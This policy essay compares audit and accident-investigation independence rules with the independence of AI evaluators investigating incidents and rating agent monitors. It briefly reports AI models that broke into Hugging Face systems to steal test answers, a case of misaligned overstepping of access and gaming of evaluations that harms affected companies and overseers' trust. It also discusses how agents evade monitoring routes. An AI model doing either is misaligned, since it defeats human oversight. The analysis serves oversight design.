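The international ethics code for accountants relies more on the client. It bars an audit firm from taking on management responsibilities, such as deciding which of the firm's own recommendations to carry out, or designing or monitoring internal controls. Before doing any other work for the client, the firm must be satisfied that the client has put someone with suitable skills in charge of the decisions. That person needn't be able to do the work but must understand its purpose and results. OpenAI and Anthropic have plenty of people who could meet this condition, but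 a smaller developer that had never built a monitor for AI agents might have nobody.

Even with a competent client, recommending and designing are harder to separate in AI than in accounting. If an auditor recommends that a company check its bank balances weekly, the company still has to work out who will do it and how. But an AI monitor may consist largely of a page of instructions to a model and a threshold for raising an alert. An evaluator that suggests wording for those instructions in an appendix has nearly finished designing the monitor, since an engineer could simply paste the wording in. A safer recommendation would describe the failure and what a repaired monitor should catch, and leave the wording to the developer.

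### What the law bars auditors from doing

Section 201 of Sarbanes-Oxley, now part of the U.S. Code, bars an auditor from providing eight kinds of service to a listed company while auditing it:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial work
- outsourced internal audit
- management functions and human resources
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
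- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

The auditors' regulator can add to the list. The company's audit committee, the independent directors who oversee the audit, must approve any other service in advance, except for small amounts of work that nobody recognised as a separate service at the time.

The SEC's Rule 2-01 (SEC, 2021) applies a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. An auditor can fail this test without providing any of the listed services. The rule also bars auditors from acting as management, "temporarily or permanently", and from performing any "ongoing monitoring function". An embedded assessor who took charge of shutting down a run for one night would break the ban on acting as management, and one who joined the rota for reviewing alerts would break the ban on monitoring.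 The rule leaves room for regularly testing whether somebody else's monitoring works.

Before 2003, an auditor could keep a client's books in limited circumstances, including an emergency, but the SEC removed that exception. In the same rules, it restricted companies from hiring people who had recently audited them, with a narrow exemption for emergencies. The SEC evidently concluded that an emergency might justify a quick hire but does not improve auditors' ability to judge their own bookkeeping.

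Under a more useful exception, the SEC allows five of the barred services, including systems design and internal audit, if it is reasonable to conclude that the results won't be subject to the audit. An AI evaluator could apply the same idea by helping to build a filter for biological weapons questions and confining its public ratings to the monitoring of agents. In 2020, the SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* narrowed the independence rules to focus on the relationships and services most likely to threaten objectivity, but kept the list of barred services.

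European rules reach further back in time. Under Article 5 of EU Regulation 537/2014, auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers may not take part in a client's management or decision-making, work on its internal audit, or act as its advocate in litigation. These bans run from the start of the period under audit until the auditor signs the report. The ban on designing internal controls over financial information also covers the previous financial year. A firm that designed such controls for a bank in 2025 could not audit the bank's 2026 accounts, even if it stopped working for the bank before 2026 began.

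Since December 2022, the international code has barred auditors of companies of significant public interest from providing any service that might create a self-review threat to the audit, however small the amounts involved. It makes an exception for advice on matters that come up during the audit. All these regimes therefore let auditors discuss what they find but restrict them from building the remedy.

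AI developers may soon have to decide how to handle internal audit too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers a team that would report to a developer's board on matters such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. One option is to outsource the function entirely. An outside evaluator might be an attractive candidate, but the SEC's objection to such contracts would apply, because whoever does a company's internal audit becomes part of the system of control that an outside auditor has to judge. The SEC does allow one-off evaluations of particular items, and METR's three-week stress tests of monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI look more like these.

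### Investigating for the board, and defending the company

The SEC's rules on suspected misconduct offer the closest comparison with an AI incident. An audit committee that doubts a subsidiary's inventory figures may hire the company's own auditor, directly or through its lawyers, to inspect the stock and analyse the accounts. The SEC expected such investigations to improve audits, because they apply the same methods as an audit, but in more depth.

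An auditor loses its independence, however, when its work supports the company's defence, for example by providing forensic accounting to help the company's lawyers fight an SEC enforcement investigation. This applies even if the accounting is identical and the auditor never appears in public, because the SEC regards the auditor as part of the team defending the client. The auditor also loses its independence if it helps defend the audit committee against a shareholder lawsuit.

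Many cases start as fact-finding and turn into a legal dispute, so what the SEC allows also depends on when the dispute begins. If it begins after the auditor has finished, the company may use the auditor's report in its defence. The auditor may testify about what it did but can't provide further services for the case. If the dispute begins partway through, the auditor may finish as long as it stays in control of its work and the company's lawyers don't direct or influence that work.

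OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack would be hard to classify under these rules. CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings and advised on changes while also assisting OpenAI's lawyers. If CrowdStrike had been an auditor, the classification would have depended largely on whether the lawyers wanted to find out what had happened or to prepare for claims. They would presumably have wanted both within days of an attack on another company. CrowdStrike does not publish ratings of OpenAI's safety, so its overlapping roles matter less. An evaluator that does publish ratings should settle in writing what its findings are for before it reads the evidence.

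The SEC's permission also assumes an independent client. Members of an audit committee can't take consulting fees from the company, and they can hire their own advisers at the company's expense. METR dealt with OpenAI itself in August. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would have been closer to an audit committee, although its members might not meet the same test.

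### When management does nothing

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act requires an auditor who sees signs of an illegal act to determine whether one has probably occurred. The auditor must then inform management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.

If senior management and the board fail to act, the auditor must decide whether the illegal act materially affects the accounts and whether the inaction would justify resigning or departing from a standard audit report. If both are true, the auditor reports this conclusion to the full board. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to give its report to the SEC. The auditor may also resign, but it must still report. Private parties can't sue the auditor over the report's contents,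 and the SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully fails to send it.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counted only 29 such reports from auditors to the SEC between 1996 and the spring of 2003. The prospect of a report may persuade most boards to act, but auditors may also avoid reaching the conclusion that would trigger one. The count can't distinguish between these explanations.

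AI evaluators have a weaker version of this procedure in their contracts. Transluce can take a dispute at OpenAI only as far as the board committee. A developer could agree that the evaluator would tell a named public authority if the committee failed to act on a serious danger within a set time. The trigger would need to be broader than "an illegal act", because lawyers could argue for months about whether an AI agent's intrusion was one. Unauthorised access to somebody else's systems would be easier to recognise. A fixed procedure would also help the evaluator stay on good terms with the developer, since the evaluator could point out that it had no choice.

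### Do other services make audits worse?

Congress based its restrictions more on scandals than on data. Researchers had little data to study until early 2001, when listed US companies had to start disclosing what they paid their auditors for non-audit work.

Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson analysed the first few months of these disclosures, from 3,074 companies, in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002). They found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services more often just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on managers' estimates (of how many customers won't pay, for example) and that a statistical model can't explain. Both are possible signs that auditors had let managers flatter their results. The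 companies' share prices also fell slightly when they disclosed the fees.

Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew challenged these results in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003), using a similar sample from the same period. They adjusted for financial performance, because companies with unusual performance tend to have unusual accruals whatever their auditors do. They also separated accruals that raised profits from those that lowered them, because investors worry mostly about the first kind. They then found no reliable link between non-audit fees and either profit-raising accruals or meeting forecasts.

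William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz studied restatements instead of accruals in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004). In a restatement, a company admits that its published accounts were wrong. Large audit firms gave the researchers confidential fee data for 1995 to 2000, which let them examine each service separately when they compared companies that had restated with similar companies that had not. They found no significant link between restatements and fees for systems design or internal audit, both of which Congress had banned. Higher fees for miscellaneous services were associated with more restatements, and higher tax fees with fewer. The SEC already knew the tax result from their comment letter, and cited it when it decided to keep allowing tax work.

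Later studies suggest that the harm, where it exists, is concentrated in particular companies and circumstances. In *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices, and Corporate Governance* (2004), David Larcker and Scott Richardson found that a higher proportion of non-audit fees was associated with larger accruals in only about 8.5% of their sample. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002) that auditors paid more for other work were no less willing to warn that a company in financial distress might fail, which is generally the warning clients hate most. However, in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (2014), Causholli, Chambers and Payne found that audits before Sarbanes-Oxley were worse where the auditor stood to sell the client more services in future. This finding is relevant to any AI evaluator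 hoping a developer will grant it deeper access later.

There is also evidence that non-audit work can improve audits. An auditor who prepares a company's tax returns learns about unusual transactions early, which may explain Kinney and colleagues' tax result. Douglas Prawitt, Nathan Sharp and David Wood's *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2012) found that, before the ban, companies that outsourced internal audit to their external auditor had a lower risk of misleading accounts than those that kept it in-house or gave it to another firm. DeFond and Jieying Zhang's *A Review of Archival Auditing Research* (2014) found little evidence that non-audit services actually damage audits, but stronger evidence that they make auditors appear less independent.

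Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Discretionary accruals are the accruals a model doesn't explain, so different models produce different estimates. Restatements are firmer evidence, but a company restates only after somebody finds the error, and an auditor that reviews its own work leniently might miss an error for years. Companies also chose which services to buy. Well-run companies may have bought more tax advice from their auditors and made fewer mistakes for unrelated reasons.

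A bigger limitation for AI evaluators is that most of these studies measured fees. A high fee shows that an auditor had something to lose, but not whether it was checking its own work. Kinney and colleagues came closest to testing self-review by isolating systems design, and they found no harm. The bans on designing systems and running internal audit therefore rest more on principle and investors' confidence than on measured damage. They may still be justified, especially since investors can't see inside an audit, but the lack of measured damage is a good reason not to extend them to every conversation about how to fix a problem. AI may be worse off than accounting in one respect. Accounting errors tend to come out eventually, when cash runs short, whereas a weak monitor can get good ratings for as long as no agent does anything serious enough to expose it.

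### Who may investigate a card breach

The payment-card industry has had to decide whether a firm that checked a company's security may investigate when that company is hacked. Businesses that handle card payments must meet a common security standard, and many hire an approved assessor to check that they do. After a suspected theft of card data, the card brands can require an investigation by an approved forensic firm. Every approved forensic firm must also be an approved assessor, so a conflict can arise when the hacked company's assessor is also approved to investigate.

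The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements For PCI Forensic Investigators (PFIs)* (2019) barred a firm from investigating any company whose compliance it had assessed in the previous three years. It also barred investigations of companies that used the firm's other products or services, apart from a few preparatory ones such as taking part in incident exercises. The firm had to refuse any contract that let the client change or approve its findings, and to avoid giving advice, for example on network hardening, that might compromise a later investigation.

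The Council was more lenient about products. An investigator that had assessed a payment application involved in the breach could still examine the application's role if it used separate staff in a separate business unit. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol resembles a product assessment, and METR could probably have found separate staff. But METR has also assessed how developers, including OpenAI, manage risk internally. A three-year ban based on that kind of work would have kept METR out of the August investigation, along with most of the other people qualified to do it. ERMProtect's *PCI PFI Retainer Program* (2026) puts the number of approved card investigators worldwide at about 20, which is small but still lets a breached shop find a firm that has never assessed it.

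The order of the work also matters. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Can a PFI Company provide QSA services to an entity*, a firm may investigate a company and then become its assessor, but is highly unlikely to be able to investigate it again afterwards. The Council's *Can a PFI Company perform subsequent PFI investigations for the same entity?* adds that a firm may also rule itself out by doing work during an investigation that changes the client's compliance. An investigator who helps with the repair may therefore be unavailable if the repair fails, when the client would most want the same people back.

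None of this has to slow a response. The PCI Security Standards Council confirmed in *Are PCI Forensic Investigators (PFIs) permitted to enter into retainer-type agreements* (2017) that a company may keep an investigator on retainer if the investigator stays independent. Its *PFI Program Guide* gives investigators five business days to produce a preliminary report. AI developers could likewise agree terms in advance with an evaluator that does no other work for them.

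The PCI Security Standards Council has since relaxed its approach. Its *Notable Updates Published to the PCI Forensic Investigator (PFI) Program* announced "more flexible" independence requirements, under which investigators attest to their independence case by case and disclose any actual or perceived conflict in their reports. The Council credited most of the changes to feedback from investigators. They are well placed to know which rules were impractical, but they also earn more when the rules let them take more clients, so their support for flexibility is weak evidence that the old rules were too strict.

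Whether a firm counts as independent can depend heavily on how it labels its work. ERMProtect offers clients an engagement of less than two days, before any breach, in which its staff "spot and remediate issues" in areas such as logging and detection. It structures this as consulting rather than an audit to preserve its independence as an investigator. This may well satisfy the current rules. But if intruders later got in through a gap in the logging, ERMProtect would be investigating a system it had helped fix, whatever the contract called the work. The SEC expected accountants to try something similar, and warned that calling a barred service a "tax service" would not make it permissible.

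### Ships in trouble

Classification societies combine these roles more fully than card investigators do. A society such as Lloyd's Register or DNV writes technical rules for ships, surveys ships against them for a fee paid by the owner, and issues safety certificates on behalf of governments. Several also run 24-hour emergency services. After a collision or grounding, a team ashore enters the damage into a computer model of the ship, prepared in advance, and calculates whether the ship will stay afloat and whether its hull will hold if the crew moves cargo or fuel. International pollution rules require oil tankers of 5,000 tonnes deadweight or more to have prompt access to such calculations.

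A surveyor from the same society may later inspect the damage and decide what repairs the ship needs to keep its certificate. This causes less trouble than it might, because the emergency team's advice concerns the next few hours and the surveyor isn't certifying that advice. The captain decides whether to follow it, and another naval architect with the same figures could repeat the calculation. As with the accountants, the stricter rule is on design. The International Maritime Organization's code for these societies bars staff who certify equipment from designing, supplying or maintaining it.

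The arrangement comes under more strain when a certified ship fails for no obvious reason. In June 2013, the container ship *MOL Comfort* broke in two in the Indian Ocean. ClassNK, the Japanese society that had classed the ship, set up a panel to investigate, published its findings in 2014 and tightened its rules for large container ships. It was explaining the failure of a hull it had approved, and it would go on to certify other ships under the new rules. The tighter rules show that self-review doesn't always end in excuses. But outsiders didn't have to rely on ClassNK's word, because the panel included academics, and the Bahamas, where the ship was registered, ran its own investigation.

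An AI evaluator could offer something like the classification societies' emergency desk at fairly low risk to its independence. During an incident, it might advise a developer on which runs to stop and which logs to copy. Much of that advice would be out of date within a day, and a record of it would let others judge it later. But the advice would be harder to repeat than a calculation of a ship's stability, so a developer should still not ask the person who gave it to certify that the response was sound.

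### Rating a monitor you suggested

METR may soon have to rate monitoring it has already criticised, if its second assessment at OpenAI goes ahead. By the SEC's reasoning, METR can report the weaknesses, describe what a repaired system should catch and later test it. But it would compromise that test if it wrote the monitor's instructions, chose the alert threshold or helped review the alerts. Apollo Research has a commercial version of the same problem because it sells its own monitoring product, Watcher. Under the 2019 card rules, Apollo could not have investigated an incident at any developer that used Watcher.

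People usually explain the danger of self-review as leniency, but a perfectly honest designer would still tend to overrate a monitor. Suppose agents can evade monitoring by ten equally common routes, and the designer thought of six. The monitor catches 95% of attempts by those six routes and 20% of attempts by the other four. If the designer also writes the test, it will probably cover the same six routes, and the monitor will score 95%. Against all ten, it would catch

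0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65%.

These figures are invented, but the 30-point gap arises because the same person imagines the attacks for both the fix and its test, even if everyone reports the results honestly. Having a close colleague design the test might not help much if both have read the same papers and worry about the same attacks.

*AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, offers a partial remedy. It tested safeguards by having a blue team design them and a red team try to defeat them. An evaluator that recommended a monitor has in effect joined the blue team. The evaluator is still the best judge of whether the original weaknesses are gone, because it knows exactly how it exploited them, and the accounting studies give some reason to value such knowledge. But someone else should choose the new attacks, and the published rating should depend mainly on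 the results of those attacks.

The evaluator may also have helped to decide what counts as a pass. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom for *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she works with clients to define "good" in every engagement, because clear standards don't exist. Fathom also points out that AI assurance has no equivalent of the independence rules for financial auditors. Someone has to set a pass mark, but the evaluator can publish it before the developer starts the repair. Otherwise it will be tempting to lower the mark to fit the results, for example by deciding afterward that catching 65% of attempts is enough.

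The developer could keep a log of the evaluator's recommendations to show how far the evaluator had taken on management's role. Each entry would record whether the developer adopted, changed or rejected the proposal, who decided, and why. If the developer's engineers had rejected a third of the proposals and rewritten another third, readers could be fairly confident that the evaluator had only advised. An evaluator whose forty proposals were all adopted unchanged probably designed the system and should leave the rating to somebody else.

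## How accident investigators use company expertise

Accountants and card investigators mostly exclude experts who have a conflict of interest. Aviation investigators work with the people who have the most to lose, including engineers from the company that built the crashed aircraft, but only to establish the facts. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a public body that investigates transport accidents, calls this the party system.

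The NTSB could hardly work without company expertise. According to its *The Party System*, the agency's staff of about 400 handles about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and about 500 in other kinds of transport. A staff of that size can't know every aircraft as well as its manufacturer does. Anyone investigating an AI developer has the same problem, because the people who understand a model best are usually the ones who trained it.

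### From the crash site to the verdict

The airline must preserve the evidence from the moment of the crash. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), people may move wreckage only to rescue someone, prevent further damage or protect the public, and should photograph or sketch it first if they can. An investigator-in-charge from the NTSB then takes control, and the NTSB alone decides when and how to test the evidence. It can enter the site, take wreckage and records, question anyone with relevant knowledge, and issue subpoenas that federal courts will enforce.

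The NTSB does not act as a first responder, so it never has to judge its own rescue work. Its investigator works with the fire and rescue commanders to protect evidence.

At the first meeting, the investigator-in-charge names the parties to the investigation. An organisation qualifies only if its staff, activities or products played a part in the accident and it can supply useful technical experts. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has a right to take part. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in January 2025, the parties included the airline, the Army, the FAA, the aircraft and engine manufacturers, and the associations of pilots and air traffic controllers, according to the Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*.

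The NTSB does not accept lawyers, insurers or anyone representing people with claims, which excludes the victims' families. Where possible, it also rejects company representatives who were directly involved in the accident. It almost never lets outside consultants join the working groups, because it wants each party to contribute knowledge of its own products.

Everyone a company sends to an investigation signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. They promise to follow the NTSB's directions, to withhold nothing relevant, and to take part for safety and not to prepare for a lawsuit. They also give up any later claim of legal privilege over information they receive by taking part. If the company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the NTSB and hand over the findings.

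NTSB investigators chair working groups on subjects such as weather and operations, where they examine the evidence with company experts. Each member signs the group's notes and can record an objection. The chair then drafts a factual report and takes comments, but doesn't need the members' agreement. Participants may not release what they learn to the public, but they may share it with colleagues who need it to fix a safety problem, as long as the company tells the NTSB about any planned improvement before making it. The same arrangement would suit an AI developer, which could begin repairs at once while investigators tracked the changes.

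NTSB staff do the analysis alone, without company experts, and the board's five members decide the probable cause at a public meeting where the parties can't address them. Each party may submit its own theory of the cause beforehand, but the NTSB puts these submissions in a public file, so anyone can compare a manufacturer's theory with the board's decision. Readers of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident can't make a similar comparison, because OpenAI commented privately on the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

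The NTSB also makes the final decision on whether to publish a company's trade secrets. It can publish confidential commercial information when it needs to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause. The company gets at least ten days' notice and may object, but it has no right to redact the information. In every AI engagement so far, the developer has decided whether its confidential information is published.

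### Independence from the regulator

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 within the new Department of Transportation, then separated the two completely in 1974. Elias (2006) explains in *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* that an investigation might call the department's own rules and oversight into question, so the public would see a conflict of interest if the investigators belonged to the department.

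Accident investigators may have to examine the regulator's own decisions, as they did with the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the pilots landed the plane. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of ordering them. In March 1974, another DC-10 lost the same cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. An investigator who answered to the FAA would have found it hard to report honestly on the FAA's role.

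The NTSB can only recommend changes, and the FAA or Congress decides whether to require them. This protects the NTSB from a self-review threat, because if it wrote the safety rules, it would have to judge its own work whenever an aircraft that complied with them crashed. However, others can ignore its recommendations. Elias reports that the NTSB had issued more than 12,000 recommendations by 2006 and that about 83% had led to acceptable improvements, though often slowly. After the Potomac collision, which killed 67 people, the transport secretary acted at once on urgent recommendations that the NTSB issued in March 2025. The final report contained 50 recommendations, and in February 2026 the NTSB (2026) told lawmakers that their bill would leave many of them undone.

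In the early 2000s, the NTSB began working more closely with the Department of Transportation's agencies when drafting recommendations, so that the agencies could carry them out sooner. Critics told Congress that this might weaken the recommendations. An evaluator who discusses a fix with a developer's engineers before publishing runs the same risk.

International rules follow similar principles. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built, registered and operated can send representatives, who may bring company engineers as advisers. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator and have unrestricted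 control of its inquiry. A country may release witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation only after weighing the harm to future investigations.

EU Regulation 996/2010 turns these principles into binding law. Each member state must have or share a permanent investigation authority that is independent of regulators and of anyone else whose interests could conflict with its work. The authority may not take instructions from anybody, and its investigators have immediate access to the site, the wreckage and the flight recorders. The authority must also have arrangements with prosecutors, who may want the same evidence. Anyone who receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to report what they are doing about it or explain why they will do nothing. AI evaluators could ask for a similar duty to reply in their contracts, which would require developers to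 respond to recommendations but not to follow them.

### RAND's study and the system's failures

In the late 1990s, NTSB chairman Jim Hall commissioned the research institute RAND to examine how the agency investigated air accidents. In the resulting report, *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system worked well under most circumstances, despite inherent conflicts of interest. But they found that concern about the system had grown as crashes became more expensive and the NTSB's findings became more important in court.

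RAND's main remedy was to bring in experts from government laboratories and universities as full members of the teams. Flight International reported that RAND thought the NTSB "insular" for making so little use of them. According to Kahl (2001), in *The Book Shelf*, RAND also suggested letting people outside the investigation, such as victims' lawyers, ask the NTSB to reconsider when new evidence emerged in a lawsuit. Six years after the study, Elias found that outside laboratories and academics still mostly played supporting roles.

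The case of TWA Flight 800 did the most to discredit the party system. The Boeing 747 exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators suspected that the air conditioning had heated vapour in a fuel tank. Boeing told them it had no studies of this, but it had one. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) reports that getting the study released took three years, the involvement of a Senate subcommittee chairman and a freedom of information request. Boeing blamed a misunderstanding between its civil and military divisions.

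Norman Mineta, who had chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the NTSB, defended the system to Salon, saying that the parties police one another. Airlines, manufacturers and unions all want to deflect blame, so each has a reason to challenge the others. Hall pointed out that Boeing itself had reported a flaw in the 737's rudder that cost more than $100 million to fix.

Mineta's argument holds for evidence that several parties can see. An airline's mechanics can contradict Boeing about the state of a rudder, but not about a study they have never heard of. This is a serious problem for AI because one developer often fills the roles of manufacturer, airline and maintenance crew. OpenAI had trained the models, was running them and held nearly all the records. Hugging Face had its own logs and no reason to protect OpenAI, so it could have been a useful opposing party, but it knew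 nothing about how OpenAI had trained the models.

Excluding parties from the analysis doesn't stop them from lobbying the people who write it. While the NTSB was investigating the 2001 crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in New York, the airline and the manufacturer, Airbus, put intense pressure on board members, according to Ellen Engleman Conners, the chairman at the time. She said this delayed the inquiry but didn't change its outcome. However, the board split over whether to reorder the causes its staff had proposed, and a majority voted to emphasize the rudder's design more and the airline's pilot training less. There was a reasonable argument for the change, and nobody has shown that lobbying produced it. But as Elias notes, even the suspicion that it did could damage trust in the NTSB.

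People's opinions of the system tend to depend on their role in it. When the NTSB reviewed its rules in 2012, the process was generally supported by the pilots' union, the airlines' association, GE Aviation and several rail unions, all of which had served as parties, directly or through their members. Green and Pounian (2016), lawyers at a firm that represents victims, criticise the access it gives to companies that victims may sue, in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*. Their complaint has some merit, since a federal appeals court had just ruled that nobody can challenge the NTSB's finding of probable cause in court.

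### The 2024 sanction of Boeing

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max 9 in flight. Boeing joined the investigation as a party. On 25 June, a senior Boeing executive told reporters about unpublished evidence and speculated about the cause. Two days later, the NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive that some of these statements were either inaccurate or unknown to its investigators. The NTSB had already warned Boeing once that year.

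The NTSB considered expelling Boeing but kept it as a party with fewer privileges. Boeing lost access to the information the investigation was producing, according to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). The NTSB also said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at a hearing in August, where Boeing, unlike the other parties, could not question anyone. It said it would also give the Justice Department details of the breach. Boeing said it deeply regretted the comments and had meant to make its responsibility for the accident clear.

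The NTSB could risk doing this because it could still compel Boeing to produce evidence. METR has no such power, so if it had a dispute with OpenAI during an investigation, METR would be the one to lose access.

The rule Boeing broke would also have changed how the public learned about the Hugging Face attack. In July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken in to steal test answers, and METR's different explanation appeared five weeks later. Under the NTSB's rule, a party to the investigation could not have published its own theory of the motive during the inquiry. An AI version would need an exception for urgent warnings, since other companies may have to close the same security hole within hours.

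Legal powers can't recover evidence that no longer exists. Boeing told the NTSB that it could find no records of the work on the door panel, and the security video from the factory had been overwritten. For AI, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the companies using their systems keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent could use. A duty to keep these records would have to apply before an incident, because the logs may be gone by the time an inquiry opens.

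### A review board without legal powers

The US government tried a looser version of this model for computer security. In 2021, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create the Cyber Safety Review Board, and the department set it up the following year. Its part-time members were federal officials and private experts, including executives from Google and Palo Alto Networks. Members had to recuse themselves from reviews in which they had a conflict of interest. The board could not issue subpoenas, and the department asked Congress for that power without success.

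The US Cyber Safety Review Board's review of Microsoft shows how much a board can achieve by questioning a company. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft cooperated with the board, which concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers obtained the key. It admitted to the board in November 2023 that the published theory was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

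Recusal was an awkward safeguard because the cloud industry has so few large companies. Google competes with Microsoft, so a Google executive might judge Microsoft too harshly. For the Microsoft review, another member served as acting deputy chair in place of Google's Heather Adkins. But if staff from every large cloud company step aside whenever the board reviews a cloud company, the board loses much of the expertise it recruited them for. This problem could be worse in AI, which has even fewer leading companies.

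The board never reviewed the SolarWinds attack of 2020, although the president's order had named it as the first subject. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, and it never issued a report. The NTSB is safer because it was created by statute, though the new president removed one of its members, Alvin Brown, later that year.

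| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | METR at OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The NTSB | The government and the board | OpenAI and METR, by agreement |
| How it gets evidence | Request or subpoena | Request | Request |
| Companies with an interest | Help to find facts, under NTSB direction | Executives serve as members and recuse themselves | OpenAI selects and supplies the evidence |
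| Who writes the conclusions | NTSB staff and board | The board | METR and Redwood |
| Who can stop the work | Congress, by changing the law | The department | OpenAI |

### What AI could borrow

AI auditors could adopt parts of the party system without a new law. METR and a developer could sign a joint statement of the facts, with any disagreements marked, and the developer could publish its own theory of the cause separately. METR would then write its analysis without showing the developer a draft, except to check for factual errors and trade secrets. Control of the evidence would need a law, because a developer that has agreed to share its records can still change its mind.

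The NTSB also depends on having its own specialists, who know enough to chair a group of Boeing engineers. Keeping them is difficult even for an established body. RAND found that NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week on average, and the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* shows that its workforce fell from 445 in the 2024 financial year to 416 in September 2025. A new AI body would have to recruit from the small group of people that developers and evaluators already compete for. The UK AI Security Institute has many of the right people but no legal right of access, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses access.

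Aircraft change slowly, so a report that takes a year can still protect passengers on the same type of aircraft for decades. AI models don't last that long. Anthropic had two successors to Mythos 5 by late September, two months after it disclosed the incidents involving that model. A slow investigation would still be useful if it found a fault in training methods that the developer was using for newer models. Investigators could also issue urgent recommendations before they finish, as the NTSB did in the Potomac case about ten months before its final report.

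Airline crashes are rare enough for the NTSB to investigate every one. AI incidents may be too common for that, and most will be too small to justify a full inquiry. The NTSB's work on road accidents is a better precedent, because it investigates only selected ones. Investigators should choose which AI incidents to examine, since a developer would be tempted to offer the ones that made it look best.

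AI investigators can rerun a saved model to see what happens, whereas air accident investigators cannot repeat a crash. This makes the NTSB's exclusive control over testing especially worth copying. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could not have decided by itself that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was unavailable for experiments.

### Proposals for a public AI investigator

Under the EU's AI Act, companies investigate their own serious incidents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they find. Several recent proposals would put a public body in charge of investigations, or at least give outsiders a right to see the evidence.

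*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes the most ambitious plan. A US government agency would have the power to obtain all the information it needed to find an incident's root cause. It could then recommend changes to the developer's security and safety measures, which the developer would have to make. The paper draws on the NTSB and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which investigates accidents and writes the rules for nuclear plants.

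Letting one agency both investigate incidents and order changes would speed up repairs, which matters when a model might attack again next week. But it would also bring back the conflict that Congress removed from transport in 1974. If a developer made every change the agency ordered and its model then caused a second incident, the agency would be investigating its own orders. Congress could avoid this by having a separate regulator order the changes, as it does in aviation.

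*Beyond Training* (2026) favours that separation, arguing that without it operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It also discusses a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to improve the AI Act by creating independent investigation authorities and separating incident reporting from liability. Engineers would probably speak more freely under such a system. But a no-blame inquiry could become a substitute for accountability, so victims and regulators would still need another way to hold a developer responsible. In aviation, lawsuits and enforcement proceed alongside the safety investigation.

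In a 2026 report on cross-border incidents, Machado, Gor and Bilgin of The Future Society, a nonprofit, call for a statutory right of access to incident data. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which cites them, goes further and proposes giving outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models, test procedures and safety cases, to contest findings, and to get answers from the supervising authority. The AI Act's panel of independent scientists can currently raise concerns but can't compel a developer to give it access. Enforceable rights would greatly reduce evaluators' dependence on developers, but someone would have to decide which evaluators deserved them, which would be difficult and probably political.

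In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that US legislators from both parties had proposed a new board for cyber and AI incidents. What happened to the earlier board suggests that a new one should be established by statute, have subpoena power and employ at least some full-time investigators. A more modest scheme in Utah, which StateScoop compares to the NTSB's reports, asks companies testing AI products under state supervision to pledge to publish investigation findings. The pledge is better than nothing, but it leaves each company to conduct the investigation.

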